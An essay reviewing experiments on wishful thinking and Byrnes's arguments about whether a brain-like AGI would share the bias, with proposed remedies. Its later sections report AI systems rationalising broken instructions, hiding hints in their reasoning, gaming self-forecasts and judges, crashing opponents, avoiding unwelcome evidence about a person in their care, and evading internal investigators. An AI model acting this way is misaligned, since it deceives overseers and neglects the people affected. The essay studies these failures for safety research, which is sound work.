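Investors prefer to look at good news even when they already know it and so have no estimate to protect. *Attention Utility* (Quispe–Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2025) studied customers of a British share-trading service. Those who logged in on a Saturday were more likely to log in again on Sunday if a share they had recently bought had gained on the Friday, although prices don't move at weekends. In an experiment, the researchers emailed investors to tell them how one of their shares had done, then offered to pay them to answer questions about it. People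 whose share had risen were 20.8% more likely to accept. In another experiment, doubling the payment had less effect on whether people accepted than whether the share had gained or lost.

This is good evidence for Byrnes's keep-or-drop rule. The comfort models don't predict it, because in those models the pleasure comes from what a person believes, and looking again at a known price doesn't change that. For the same reason, the study can't show that wishes change beliefs. It does show one drawback of avoidance, which is that investors with a losing share also traded their other shares less because they weren't logging in.

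### Stripes and electric shocks

To test whether a wish changes a belief, an experimenter has to give people the same evidence and vary only what they hope it shows. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, did this with 60 people at a laboratory in Amsterdam. In each round, participants saw a patch of stripes for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. If it tilted in one of those directions, they had a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within eight seconds, whatever they answered. The direction linked to shocks changed between blocks of rounds, so a general preference for one side couldn't explain the results.

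Wishful thinkers should make more mistakes when the true pattern is dangerous. Participants gave the right answer 72.3% of the time for safe patterns and 68.6% for dangerous ones. Three more experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money and varied the task.

| Task | Participants | Threat | Accuracy gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch of stripes | 60 | Shock | 4.1 |
| One patch of stripes | 221 | Loss of money | 16.5 |
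| Eight patches over four seconds | 426 | Loss of money | 4.3 |
| 100 red and blue dots, up to 40 seconds | 407 | Loss of money | 8.5 |

More ambiguous evidence increased the bias in all four experiments. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 8 points for the stripes that were hardest to read and about 2.5 points for the others.

Engelmann and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations. One was that participants thought their answers caused the losses. But the gap was similar for the 81% who correctly said afterwards that their answers didn't (8.3 points) and for the rest (9.7 points). The other was that fear made people answer carelessly. Accuracy should then have been highest when there was no threat, but it fell between the figures for safe and dangerous patterns. Fear therefore seems to have pushed answers in one direction rather than making them more random.

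But a person can answer "left" without quite believing it. Engelmann and colleagues cite a 2007 meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl, which found that wishes affected people's predictions but not the probabilities they gave. They therefore also asked participants in the shock experiment how confident they were, with a chance at a €20 prize that rewarded honest figures. Participants' confidence shifted by about as much as their answers. Few people would give up a chance at €20 to keep up a pretence that nobody else would see, so their beliefs probably shifted.

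### What money and feedback changed

If people weigh the comfort of a belief against the losses from being wrong, as Brunnermeier and Parker suppose, a bigger prize for accuracy should reduce the bias. In the online version of the stripes task, the gap was 16.6 points with a prize of 10 pence and 17.0 points with a prize of £8. Participants took longer and said they concentrated harder for the larger prize, but they were no less biased. Augias and Barreto cite a 2019 experiment by Coutts that also suggests mental effort or discomfort, rather than the losses from mistakes, limits wishful beliefs.

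The size of the threat mattered less than Caplin and Leahy's formula predicts. In the formula, a wish multiplies a person's odds, and a loss 50 times as bad raises the multiplier to the 50th power. If the fear of losing 10 pence multiplied the odds of a safe pattern by 1.1, the fear of losing £5 would multiply them by about 117. In the experiment, the larger loss raised the gap by 2.7 points, which could easily be chance. A £5 loss may not feel 50 times as bad as a 10 pence loss, but participants said it made them more anxious. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people can deceive themselves freely up to a certain point but no further, which resembles the cap in Burgh and Melo's model.

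The prospect of a gain didn't produce wishful thinking. In a fifth experiment with 600 people, half started with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever a certain pattern appeared, while the others started with nothing and gained 50 pence whenever a certain pattern appeared. The average payout was the same for both groups. People facing losses were about 14 points less accurate when the pattern meant a loss, while those hoping for gains were about 5 points more accurate when the pattern brought them no money. The second group may have been hedging, since a correct bet on "no gain" partly makes up for missing the gain. The reversal was small and not significant among people who described themselves as risk-seeking.

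This is awkward for Byrnes. His theory predicts that people will favour the thought "I've won 50 pence" because it is appealing. He also holds that anxiety keeps attention on danger, which should have made frightened participants too pessimistic. Instead, people who reported more anxiety about losing money tended to show slightly more wishful thinking. Perhaps a mild worry about 50 pence isn't strong enough to hold attention, but then Byrnes needs to specify how strong a worry has to be.

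Alexander's idea that beliefs are partly trainable fits the small bias that remained when people couldn't choose the evidence. But if reward had trained the bias during the experiments, it should have grown with practice. It grew in one experiment, shrank in another (though not significantly) and showed no clear trend in the other two. Any training must have happened mostly before the experiments.

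None of the four experiments told participants after each answer whether it was right, so they provide little evidence about the effect of quick feedback. A study of American football fans provides some. Massey, Simmons and Armor asked fans to predict results every week of the 2008 season. Fans were as over-optimistic about their own teams after four months as after four weeks, despite prizes for accuracy. Weekly results are quicker feedback than people get on most political opinions, but one defeat doesn't prove that a 60% forecast was wrong.

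### Stopping when the answer is welcome

Wishes can also affect how long people keep gathering evidence. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, had 84 people watch telephones and televisions pass along a conveyor belt. The belt was in either a telephone factory, which made mostly telephones, or a television factory, which made mostly televisions. Participants had to say which factory they were in, and could answer whenever they liked. Each had "invested" in one type of factory, and gained points if they were in it or lost points if they were in the other, whatever they answered. They earned extra points for a correct answer.

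Participants mistook 31% of the unwelcome factories for welcome ones, but only 25% of the welcome factories for unwelcome ones. They also watched fewer items before deciding they were in a welcome one. A repeat with 92 people gave the same results.

The researchers explained these choices with a drift-diffusion model, in which a running total of the evidence starts between two thresholds, each item moves it towards one of them, and the person answers when it reaches one. A wish could move the starting point or change how fast the total moves, and the best-fitting model included both effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, the total started at 0.512 instead of 0.5, slightly closer to the welcome answer, and it moved faster when the factory really was the welcome one. The estimated speed differed in this way for 87% of participants.

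Byrnes can easily explain the early stopping, because deciding to stop watching is an action, and valence governs actions. The difference in speed is harder for him to explain, because it suggests that people treated the items unequally even while watching. *The Cognitive Mechanisms Behind Wishful Predictions* reports the same two effects in 147 people who predicted the colour of a square chosen at random from a two-colour grid. They needed less evidence to predict the colour they wanted, and also more readily saw the grid as supporting it.

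However, a difference in speed doesn't have to come from a wish. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* describes a perceptual task with little emotional content, in which people who were confident in a choice then gave more weight to evidence that supported it. A wish might only need to influence someone's first guess, which this ordinary confirmation bias could then reinforce. That would fit Byrnes's account, which mainly requires wishes to affect which thought comes up and stays.

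### Good news and bad news about oneself

Tali Sharot and her colleagues have long argued that people learn more from good news than from bad. In their 2011 experiment, volunteers estimated their own chances of misfortunes such as burglary, learned the average person's chances, and then estimated again. Their estimates moved further towards the average when it was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher. In a 2016 review, Sharot and Neil Garrett treated this as a general feature of how people form beliefs about themselves. Because the experimenters chose the news, volunteers couldn't simply have avoided the bad news.

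In 2016 Punit Shah and colleagues argued that someone with no bias at all could produce this pattern. Suppose a woman thinks that half of all people get a certain disease. She doesn't smoke, which halves her odds, so she puts her own risk at 33%. She then learns that the true average is 43%. The experimenters count this as bad news, because 43% is higher than her own estimate. But it is lower than the 50% she had assumed for the average person, so she correctly lowers her estimate to 27%, and it looks as though she has ignored bad news. If the true average were 23%, which is also 10 points from her own estimate, she would drop to 13%, and the experimenters would record a large response to good news.

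Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the bias remained when they sorted news by what people had believed about the average, and when they compared people's updates with those of an ideal reasoner. Burton, Harris and colleagues answered in 2022 with experiments on neutral life events, for which no news is good or bad, and still found unequal updating. This is strong evidence that the method produces at least some of the asymmetry. Engelmann and colleagues also criticize the original experiments for not varying what people wished for, and note that studies of news about people's own abilities have given mixed results. The shock experiments, which did vary the wish, are better evidence that wishes change beliefs.

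### When a feeling counts as evidence

David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger argued in 2024 that a person can think wishfully while updating her beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires. As evidence comes in, someone with a goal feels better or worse than she expected to, and the two propose that she treats this feeling as additional information.

Suppose two people who have bet on different horses look at a blurred photograph of the end of a race. Both think the chances are even, and each feels a small lift in mood on seeing the photograph. If each believes that such a lift is twice as likely when their own horse has won, each should raise their odds of winning from 1:1 to 2:1, or about 67%. Both calculated correctly, but their probabilities add up to more than 100%.

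Their mistake is in what they assume about the lift. If people feel it whatever the photograph shows, it isn't evidence of what is in the photograph, and someone who knew this would ignore it. So the argument shows that wishful thinking is compatible with correct updating, but not that it leads to accurate beliefs.

Engelmann and colleagues tested a stricter version, in which people understand how their own impressions arise, so their beliefs must average out to the true rate. The dangerous pattern appeared half the time, so such people should on average give it a probability of 50%. Participants averaged 48.57%, a small but statistically significant shortfall. This is evidence against the version in which people allow for their own bias, but not against one in which they mistake relief for evidence.

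Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, checked Melnikoff and Strohminger's analysis. They reproduced the results of the first two of the five experiments after rewriting some of the code. They also found that the results of the first three held when they added back participants who had been excluded for failing attention checks. They couldn't check the fourth because its data weren't available. These checks make calculation errors less likely, but they don't test the idea on new participants.

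Byrnes's account allows for this explanation, since he thinks the world-model also receives valence as an input. If a flash of stripes could be either "left" or "right" and "left" feels better, predictive learning might lead the world-model to use that feeling as evidence for "left". Wishes could then change beliefs even if the person gave all the evidence equal attention. But the world-model should learn to ignore such feelings wherever quick feedback shows that they predict nothing.

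### Could inner attention explain the bias?

The shock experiments rule out the simplest form of Byrnes's loophole, in which wishes matter only because people choose their sources. But his prediction of no bias applies to people who take in all the evidence equally, and showing people a pattern doesn't ensure that they do. The flash was too short for participants to move their eyes to a new spot, which takes about 200 milliseconds, though people can attend to part of what they see without moving their eyes. Participants knew beforehand which tilt was dangerous, so they may have been readier to notice the safe one. They could also take their time answering, and may have searched their fading memory of the flash for signs of the safe tilt.

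In the dot task, a small difference in attention would be enough to produce a wishful judgment. Suppose a screen shows 52 red dots and 48 blue ones, and a red majority may cost the participant money. If she notices every blue dot but misses one red dot in ten, she registers about 47 red dots and 48 blue, so blue seems to be in the majority even though she hasn't seen any dots that aren't there.

Consistent with this explanation, participants who said they always counted the dots showed only a small bias, which was not statistically significant, and they were right 88% of the time. Counting makes a person attend to every dot. But it also removes most of the doubt, so the comfort models predict the same result. Also, only 36 people said they always counted.

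Eye tracking could help to separate these explanations. Engelmann and colleagues recorded answers and response times, but not where people looked. A new version of the dot task could measure how long each participant looks at the red and the blue dots. Byrnes would expect people to look less at the colour that threatens a loss, and those who look at it least to be the most biased. If people looked equally at both colours and were still biased, the bias couldn't come from where they looked.

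A participant may look equally at both colours without paying them equal attention, so a stricter test would show the dots one at a time in the centre of the screen and have her press a key for the colour of each. Correct key presses would show that she had registered every dot. The researcher could also wait until the dots had gone before saying which colour threatened a loss. Her wishes then couldn't have affected what she took in, although she could still search her memory selectively. To limit this, the researcher could keep a running count of both colours on the screen and ask her to judge something the count leaves uncertain, such as which colour is more common in the large box the dots came from.

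If the bias survived all this, Byrnes could no longer explain it by selection. He would have to accept that reward trains some beliefs, as Alexander thinks, or that the world-model treats a pleasant feeling as evidence. If the bias disappeared when people learned about the threat only afterwards, the shock experiments would support him after all. Without such measurements, he could always say that a biased person must have attended more to the welcome evidence, so no result could count against him.

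Even a clear answer might not apply to the tax letter. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, note that biases resembling motivated reasoning appear even in abstract learning tasks unrelated to a person's self-image. It is still unknown whether these biases share a mechanism with biased reasoning about politics or health. A person judging stripes sees the evidence for a fraction of a second and makes one quick decision. The woman with the letter has weeks in which to remember old leaflets, avoid the drawer and think of reasons not to worry, so selection has many more chances to affect what she believes.

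## Would a brain-like AGI think wishfully?

Byrnes studies how brains choose their thoughts because he expects someone to build a brain-like AGI, a general AI that learns a world-model by prediction and uses a learned value function to choose its thoughts and actions. Whether such an AI would think wishfully depends on why people think wishfully.

If people deceive themselves because it helped their ancestors persuade others, an AI would have no reason to share the trait unless engineers recreated the pressure by accident, for example by rewarding it for winning over customers who are quick to spot a bluff. If the cause is two planners that work against each other, engineers could easily avoid it by building just one. Alexander's partly trainable beliefs would arise only if engineers let reward adjust the world-model. But if wishful thinking comes from searching for appealing thoughts, an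 AI that uses the same search would have the same bias.

In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes grants that the persuasion theory is probably true on the margin, but he guesses that there is no practical way to build a general AI whose desires don't affect its beliefs. He thinks doing so would require giving up a lot of competence, for instance by accepting an AI that learns slowly or needs far more data.

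### Byrnes's dilemma

In a December 2023 footnote, Byrnes gives an argument that he calls "pretty watertight". If an AI can use its full intelligence and motivation to steer its own thinking and pick out the information most worth learning from, its desires help decide what it thinks about and learns, so it will be at least somewhat prone to motivated reasoning. If it can't, Byrnes found it hard to believe that it would ever do innovative science at or above a human level. His examples of AIs that can't were OpenAI's 2023 language model GPT-4 and AIXItl, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions by running every program up to a fixed length.

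Suppose an AI developing a drug could run 1,000 experiments, of which 10 would teach it something important. If it runs them in random order, it will need about 91 on average to reach the first important one. An AI that can judge which experiments look promising might need five. But it makes that judgement with a value function that has also learned how much reward depends on the drug working, so experiments that could show that the drug doesn't work look less attractive than they should. An AI that picks at random doesn't have this bias, but it would be too slow to be useful.

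The first half of the dilemma is a fairly weak claim, since an AI that was one percentage point too confident in its drug would satisfy it. As in the widget designer's case, the first half also requires the value function to be wrong somewhere. The second half is a bolder prediction that can now be tested.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The day after its release, following several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Mathematicians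 had been trying to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, so the proof clearly counts as innovative.

The proof refutes Byrnes only if Claude can't steer its own thinking, because he doubted that an AI without that ability could do original work. If Claude can steer its thinking, the proof is what he would expect, and Claude should also be susceptible to motivated reasoning.

The proof itself can't show whether Claude has the bias. A mathematician who badly wants a lemma to be true may waste a month on it, but the checker will still reject a false step. Wishful thinking could have slowed the search for a proof without leaving any trace in the result.

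### Where language models fall

Byrnes discussed how language models get their abilities in two posts in July 2026, four months before the Riemann proof. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, he argues that they come mostly from imitation. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human text, then learns from examples that experts wrote for it. Companies train it by reinforcement learning only after these steps, using problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

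He doesn't deny that this last stage matters. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps, and a model trained only by imitation gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is 1 in 10²⁰. If reinforcement learning raises the chance for each step to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. The practical difference is enormous, but the model could already take each step before reinforcement learning.

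Byrnes also estimates, in bits, how much each stage contributes, where one bit halves the possibilities. In an example with invented numbers, imitation raises a model's chance of doing some task from almost nothing to 0.1%, which takes 322 bits. Reinforcement learning then raises it from 0.1% to 90%, which takes about 10 bits.

This doesn't settle which side of the dilemma the models belong to, because the bits that reinforcement learning supplies may be the ones that steer. One study that Byrnes cites concluded that it mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning moves it already knows, such as pressing on, backtracking, re-examining an assumption or trying another strategy. Deciding when to re-examine an assumption is a way of steering one's own thinking, and here reward trains the decision. (Byrnes takes this as a good default picture but warns that the study is old by the standards of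 the field.)

Reasoning models therefore seem to fall between the two sides of the dilemma. They choose which line of thought to pursue, and reward has shaped how they choose, but they learned most of their knowledge and reasoning steps by imitation. The dilemma doesn't cover such an AI, because it only separates AIs that can steer their thinking with their full intelligence and motivation from those that can't. A natural extension would be that an AI becomes more prone to wishful thinking as it gains control over its own thoughts.

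A brain-like AGI would be a much clearer case than a language model. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Byrnes places human brains entirely in the category of algorithms that choose actions by reinforcement learning and search, and language models mostly outside it. An AI that worked like the brain would constantly steer its own thoughts, so the first half of the dilemma would fully apply to it.

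In July Byrnes also responded to the mathematical results that AI had produced by then. He pointed out that mathematicians could understand them quickly with concepts they already had, which he compared to learning a man's name. Mastering advanced number theory, by contrast, takes a teenager years and leaves her with notes that her younger self couldn't have read. He still believed that people can figure things out in a way that language models never will, though he didn't defend this belief and found it hard to turn into concrete predictions.

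This is a narrower claim than the one he made in 2023. Human mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so proving it is surely innovative science at or above a human level. If the test is now whether an AI can build a whole new field with its own concepts, hardly any human scientist would pass it either. The second half of the dilemma therefore holds only if Claude steers its own thinking well enough to fall under the first half. That may well be true, but then even an AI that only partly steers its thinking can do original science, so an engineer might be able to get the competence without all of the bias.

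### Grading two questions differently

The designer who can't bring himself to look for faults in his widget uses one value function for two jobs. The thought "and then the widget will fail" should count against a plan when he is deciding what to do, but when he is looking for faults it is a success and should encourage him to keep going. A reader of Byrnes's post objected that an AI needn't share this limitation. Human brains have little ability to change how they assess a thought from one moment to the next, but an engineer could give an AI adjustable settings, or let it feed its value function the question it was working on.

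In the earlier example, each thought about failure had a valence of −4, made up of −1 for the tedium of searching and −3 for the failed widget. An AI could flip the sign of the second number whenever it was checking for faults. Each thought would then have a valence of −1 + 3 = +2, and this search would be as appealing as looking for ways to open a coconut.

The reader also argued that an AI could simulate things more thoroughly than people do. He suggested that human imagination never fully takes over because a person who got completely lost in an imagined world would once have been eaten by a tiger. An AI, in his view, could safely run a complete simulation of itself, including a version of itself that wanted the widget to fail.

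Byrnes didn't rule this out, but he guessed, without much confidence, that it wouldn't work. He doubted that planning and checking can be cleanly separated. An architect sketching a roof may ask herself every few seconds whether it would leak, then move a line and carry on. An AI that labelled each thought as planning or checking would often get it wrong. If it mislabelled the choice of a hinge as checking, for example, it would favour a weak hinge because that leads to a failure, which is useful in a test but disastrous in the finished product.

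His other doubt concerns how an AI divides its time between planning and checking, which it needs a single scale to compare. Suppose an hour of design work is worth 4, and an hour of checking is worth 10 because it catches faults early. If the AI's value function also gives −8 to the prospect of finding a fault, it will value the hour of checking at 2 and go on designing. The reversed grading would have made checking pleasant, but the AI never starts checking. An engineer could require an hour of checking for each hour of design, but that would be too much for a paper clip and too little for a bridge.

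People manage some of this separation. A novelist happily plans a murder, and a doctor thinks calmly about a tumour. Byrnes would explain both by habits that make the unpleasant thought appealing in context, and he told the reader that an AI with separate grading would end up almost the same as one that had learned such habits. So he and the reader disagree less about whether the bias can be cured than about whether engineers would code the cure or the AI would learn it from experience. A coded cure has the advantage of being there from the first day, before the AI has made the mistakes that would teach it the habit.

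### Would it learn to correct itself?

Byrnes sometimes says that people who want future AIs to have accurate beliefs should enrol them in classes at CFAR, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, and have them read *The Scout Mindset*, a book on the same subject. He is partly joking, because he expects a sufficiently smart AI to see for itself that accurate beliefs are useful. He thinks it would sign up for the classes or reinvent the ideas, and end up with many habits that correct for most of the flaws in its design.

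This is plausible for tasks like packing an umbrella, where mistakes show up quickly, but less plausible where failures are rare. Suppose skipping a check gains an AI 1 unit of reward each time, but one time in twenty it leads to a failure that loses it 50. Each skipped check then loses the AI 1.5 units on average. After twenty skipped checks, though, there is a 36% chance that nothing has gone wrong yet, and an AI in that position has learned only that skipping saves effort.

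An AI could have far more experience to learn from than a person does. Byrnes expects AGIs to be able to work as many copies that exchange knowledge and memories. If one in twenty skipped checks led to a failure, 1,000 copies that each skipped twenty checks would see about 1,000 failures between them, which would make the risk of skipping checks obvious. But if a failure takes years to appear, like a crack that forms in a bridge after thirty years, having more copies wouldn't help them find out sooner.

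A smart AI doesn't have to learn every lesson from experience. It can reason that skipping checks is a mistake without ever seeing a bridge crack, and it might carry habits from subjects with quick feedback to subjects without it. People can do both, with mixed results. The American football fans who stayed over-optimistic about their own teams all season saw a result every week, and most had presumably heard of bias. An AI could be much better than people at applying a general lesson when it has a strong wish, but Byrnes gives no evidence that it would be.

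Some decisions offer no feedback until it is too late. Byrnes gives the example of an AI deciding whether to delete part of its own reward function. In most versions of model-based reinforcement learning, a part that has never produced any reward doesn't affect what the AI wants now. A capable AI might therefore delete that part permanently, and only later encounter the situation where it would have mattered. This mistake is about value and needn't involve a false belief, but it has the same cause as the slow correction of political opinions, which is that nothing has had the chance to correct the value function.

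Correcting the bias also wouldn't make an AI safe. Byrnes's main worry about AI of this kind is that it would be indifferent to human welfare, and an indifferent AI is more dangerous with realistic plans than with wishful ones, because realistic plans are more likely to work.

### What reward-trained language models do

Researchers can't test a brain-like AGI, but they can test language models that have learned from reward. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, with rewards for certain behaviours and then gave it instructions that forbade them. The model wrote plausible justifications for breaking the instructions and played down the possible harm. Most leading language models spotted the problem when they judged this reasoning, but smaller ones missed some cases and were occasionally persuaded by it.

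The instructions came after the training, so the model hadn't been rewarded for these particular excuses. It had learned a behaviour, and when the instructions got in the way, it produced a reason to carry on, which looks a lot like what the Civilization player does at 10 pm.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied a related pattern by giving models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one answer. The models shifted towards that answer and sometimes wrote out reasoning that supported it without mentioning the hint.

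These results are imperfect evidence about a brain-like AGI, partly because reward works differently in a language model. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes says a huge difference is that brains store beliefs and desires in different parts and language models don't. When reward changes a language model, it can adjust any of the connections that hold its knowledge, as the god's learning rule did to Ned. If Llama came to treat a harmful act as less harmful, reward might have altered the belief directly. Reward couldn't directly change a brain-like AGI's world-model, so the AGI could at most look for reassuring evidence.

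A model can also write a rationalisation without believing it, just as a lawyer can write a convincing defence of a client she thinks is guilty. It can write that an act is harmless while the rest of its processing treats the act as harmful. Companies mostly reward a model's final answer and ignore its reasoning, so training doesn't force that reasoning to be a true account. One way to check would be to ask the model about the same act before and after the training, in a new conversation where it has nothing to justify. If its estimate of the harm hadn't changed, the model would have learned to make excuses without coming to believe them.

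Imitation is another possible cause. Human writing is full of people explaining why a rule doesn't apply to them this time, and a model that learned to write from people will have learned this too. The model could produce a self-serving argument without having anything that works like a wish. In the experiment with hints, it isn't clear that the model had any preference about the answer, and it may have deferred to whoever gave the hint.

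Training could also strengthen excuses where the rule is already in place. When a model's attempt earns a reward, training makes every word of that attempt somewhat more likely. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 60% of the attempts in which it first writes an excuse, but in only 20% of the others. If only breaking the rule earns the reward, attempts with excuses earn it three times as often, so excuses become more common even though nobody rewarded them directly. Byrnes accepts that this kind of indirect effect can also occur in brain-like AI, where reward can favour a thought that turned up by chance.

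So the experiments show that reward can produce motivated arguments in a machine that has no audience to deceive and no evolutionary history of persuasion. They are better evidence for Alexander's explanation, in which reward acts on beliefs, than for Byrnes's. Testing Byrnes's explanation would require an AI that has a separate world-model and can choose what to look at, and a prize that depends on the world being a certain way.

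### An AI that would rather not know

Byrnes hopes that engineers could give an AGI something like human compassion, and his theory of wishful thinking suggests how this could go wrong. In his account, compassion is a reward that depends on beliefs, so such an AGI might be rewarded for believing that people are well. It could then avoid finding out that some people were unhappy, although it couldn't simply make itself believe that everyone was happy.

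Suppose an AI looks after a man who lives alone, and there is a 20% chance that he has fallen ill. The AI gets a reward of −10 for each day it thinks he is probably ill, and 0 for every other day. If it doesn't phone him, it gets 0. If it phones, there is a 20% chance that it learns he is ill. He then recovers in three days with its help, and it gets a total of −30 over those days. The average reward for phoning is −6, so the AI doesn't phone.

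At first this is only avoidance, since the AI still accurately puts the chance of illness at 20%. It becomes wishful thinking if the AI then recalls the man's cheerful call last month but not his cough during it, and lowers its estimate to 5%.

The AI would behave better if it were likely to learn of the illness anyway. Suppose it later learns of an untreated illness with probability $q$, and that this is worth −100 to it. Not phoning is now worth −0.2 × $q$ × 100, or −20$q$, which is worse than −6 once $q$ is more than 30%. This AI would take good care of people whose troubles it always learns about, and neglect people whose troubles stay hidden from it.

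Making the penalty proportional to the probability of illness would reduce the problem. The AI would then get −2 for every day it stayed in doubt, so phoning would be better whenever the doubt would otherwise last more than three days. Uncertainty about someone's welfare would itself be unpleasant, which would give the AI a reason to resolve it. It isn't clear whether human compassion works more like this rule or the first one. People worry about a friend who hasn't called, but they also avoid the news from a war.

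Byrnes says that because of indirect routes like these, human social instincts are less reliably kind than they seem in theory. He refers to a post on "sympathy reward" for everyday examples. He also describes a version in which the belief stays accurate but stops having any effect. He thinks some autistic adults find their innate reactions to other people so overwhelming that they learn in childhood to avoid triggering them, such as by avoiding eye contact. Such a person knows when someone is angry with her, but the knowledge doesn't set off the reaction it would in someone else. The equivalent in an AI would be a world-model that correctly represented people's suffering and a reward system that no longer responded to it.

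These failures need different tests. Testers would have to hide the suffering to find an AI that avoids looking for it, because an AI that sees a sick man will help him under either reward rule. To find an AI whose beliefs no longer motivate it, they would have to show it the suffering and see whether it acted.

### Reward for accurate forecasts

The most direct remedy is to make accuracy rewarding in itself. A reader suggested to Byrnes that engineers could train AIs to do well in forecasting tournaments, and Byrnes thought this was a good idea as long as it wasn't an AI's only motivation. An AI motivated this way would find the search for bad news appealing, just as a person who takes pride in checking their plans does.

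Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a widget has a 30% chance of failing. A designer who says 30% scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 on average, and one who wishfully says 10% scores 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25. The wishful designer does worse on average, but he gets the better score whenever a widget works, which is 70% of the time. It would take about 84 widgets before the honest designer's average lead was twice its standard error. Scoring can teach an AI something only if the AI makes many forecasts and the outcomes arrive in reasonable time.

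The main obstacle to training AI forecasters has been the wait for outcomes. In The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Dan Schwarz, who runs the forecasting company FutureSearch, explains that people usually find out who is good from year-long tournaments, which doesn't work for AI. Trainers can instead use questions whose answers are already known and hide everything published after the question was asked. *Advancing Event Forecasting through* (2025) recommends drawing on public databases, such as economic indicators, and on web news, so that models can be trained at scale and evaluated quickly. In *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, ivy0 describes training DeepSeek V3.1, an open model of moderate size, this way, after which it beat much larger closed models on 100 questions that had already resolved.

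Questions about the distant future are harder to score. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, compares forecasts on a question that won't resolve until 2040. One AI gave 7%, another gave 8.8%, and a human with an excellent record said 5% to 10%. Their agreement is encouraging, but three forecasters who read the same optimistic sources would also agree. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch of the forecasting company Good Judgment argues that the excitement exceeds the evidence. He notes that the only leaderboard comparing AIs with his company's best human forecasters uses two-year-old human predictions about different questions.

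An AI that forecasts well might still think wishfully about its own plans. It can learn to predict inflation and elections without having to overcome wishful thinking, because it has no stake in either. Engineers could add questions about the AI's own work, such as whether its widget will pass next month's test. But the AI can influence these outcomes, so it could score well by predicting failure and then building a bad widget. Byrnes illustrates how readily AIs find such loopholes with a program that evolved to play a form of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. It learned to request moves so far away that its opponent ran out of memory and crashed.

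Another limit, which Byrnes points out in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, is that a penalty for lying is really a penalty for getting caught lying, because a reward function can respond only to what it detects. Similarly, a reward for accuracy applies only to questions that somebody eventually checks. An AI trained this way could learn to be careful only about those questions. Experience also corrects wishful thinking least on the questions that nobody checks.

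### Separate critics

Another remedy is to give different parts of the AI different rewards. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing a solar panel and reporting to its designers. If a single reward for better solar panels trains both the inventing and the talking, the AI may choose its words to get what it wants. He suggests giving the part that chooses words its own reward for clear and honest communication, independent of the solar panel. He offers this as a direction to explore and says he has no specific plan.

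The same approach could apply to attention. One part of the AI could decide what to investigate and earn reward for finding whatever changes the AI's predictions most, whether or not the finding is welcome. The AI would then look into a fault in its widget for the same reason that people look at lions. Different parts would do the planning and the checking, so the AI wouldn't have to tell the two apart within a single train of thought. But something would still have to decide how much time each part gets, and if the planning part decides, it can give the checking part too little.

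Byrnes thinks a smart AI wouldn't necessarily resent or remove its independent investigator. He says that if he could rewire his own brain, he wouldn't make his vision serve his wishes, because he wants to see what is there. An AI that understood wishful thinking might keep the investigator for the same reason. The danger comes earlier, in a period he calls the Fraught Valley, when the AI might be clever enough to mislead the investigator but not yet see any reason to leave it alone. Before then, it isn't capable enough to undermine its other parts, and afterward it may understand why it shouldn't.

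### Outside checks

Outside checks don't depend on the AI's motives. The best are like the Lean proof checker, which accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, regardless of any arguments made for it. Few subjects allow this kind of check, and in the others a person or another AI would have to do the checking. Companies could cheaply run a copy of the AI as a red team, with a reward for finding faults in the original's plan. The copy would want the plan to fail, so it would have no reason to avoid looking for flaws, but it would still share any false beliefs the original had at the time of copying.

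Byrnes is wary of using a learned judge as the source of reward. He imagines paying a smart, resourceful person for years to get the highest possible marks from a language model acting as judge, and expects she would end up very good at tricking it. A capable AI in her position would do the same, and the smaller judges that Llama's excuses persuaded show that an AI can sometimes get past a judge without training to do so. This is less of a problem if people use the judge's verdict only to decide whether to trust a plan and never feed it back to the AI as reward.

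Inspectors might also be able to read the AI's beliefs directly. In a brain-like AGI, the world-model would be separate from the desires, so an inspector who found the right part could compare what the AI believes with what it says. This would help catch lies but not wishful thinking, because a wishful AI sincerely believes what it says. For example, the designer who skipped most of the bad news about his widget really was 89% confident, so an inspector who could read his mind would find that same figure.

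The inspector would learn more from a record of what the AI had looked at, because she could see that its selection was lopsided. She could then show the AI the evidence it had skipped. If its world-model learns by prediction, as Byrnes supposes, seeing that evidence should correct its confidence whether or not it wants the widget to work.
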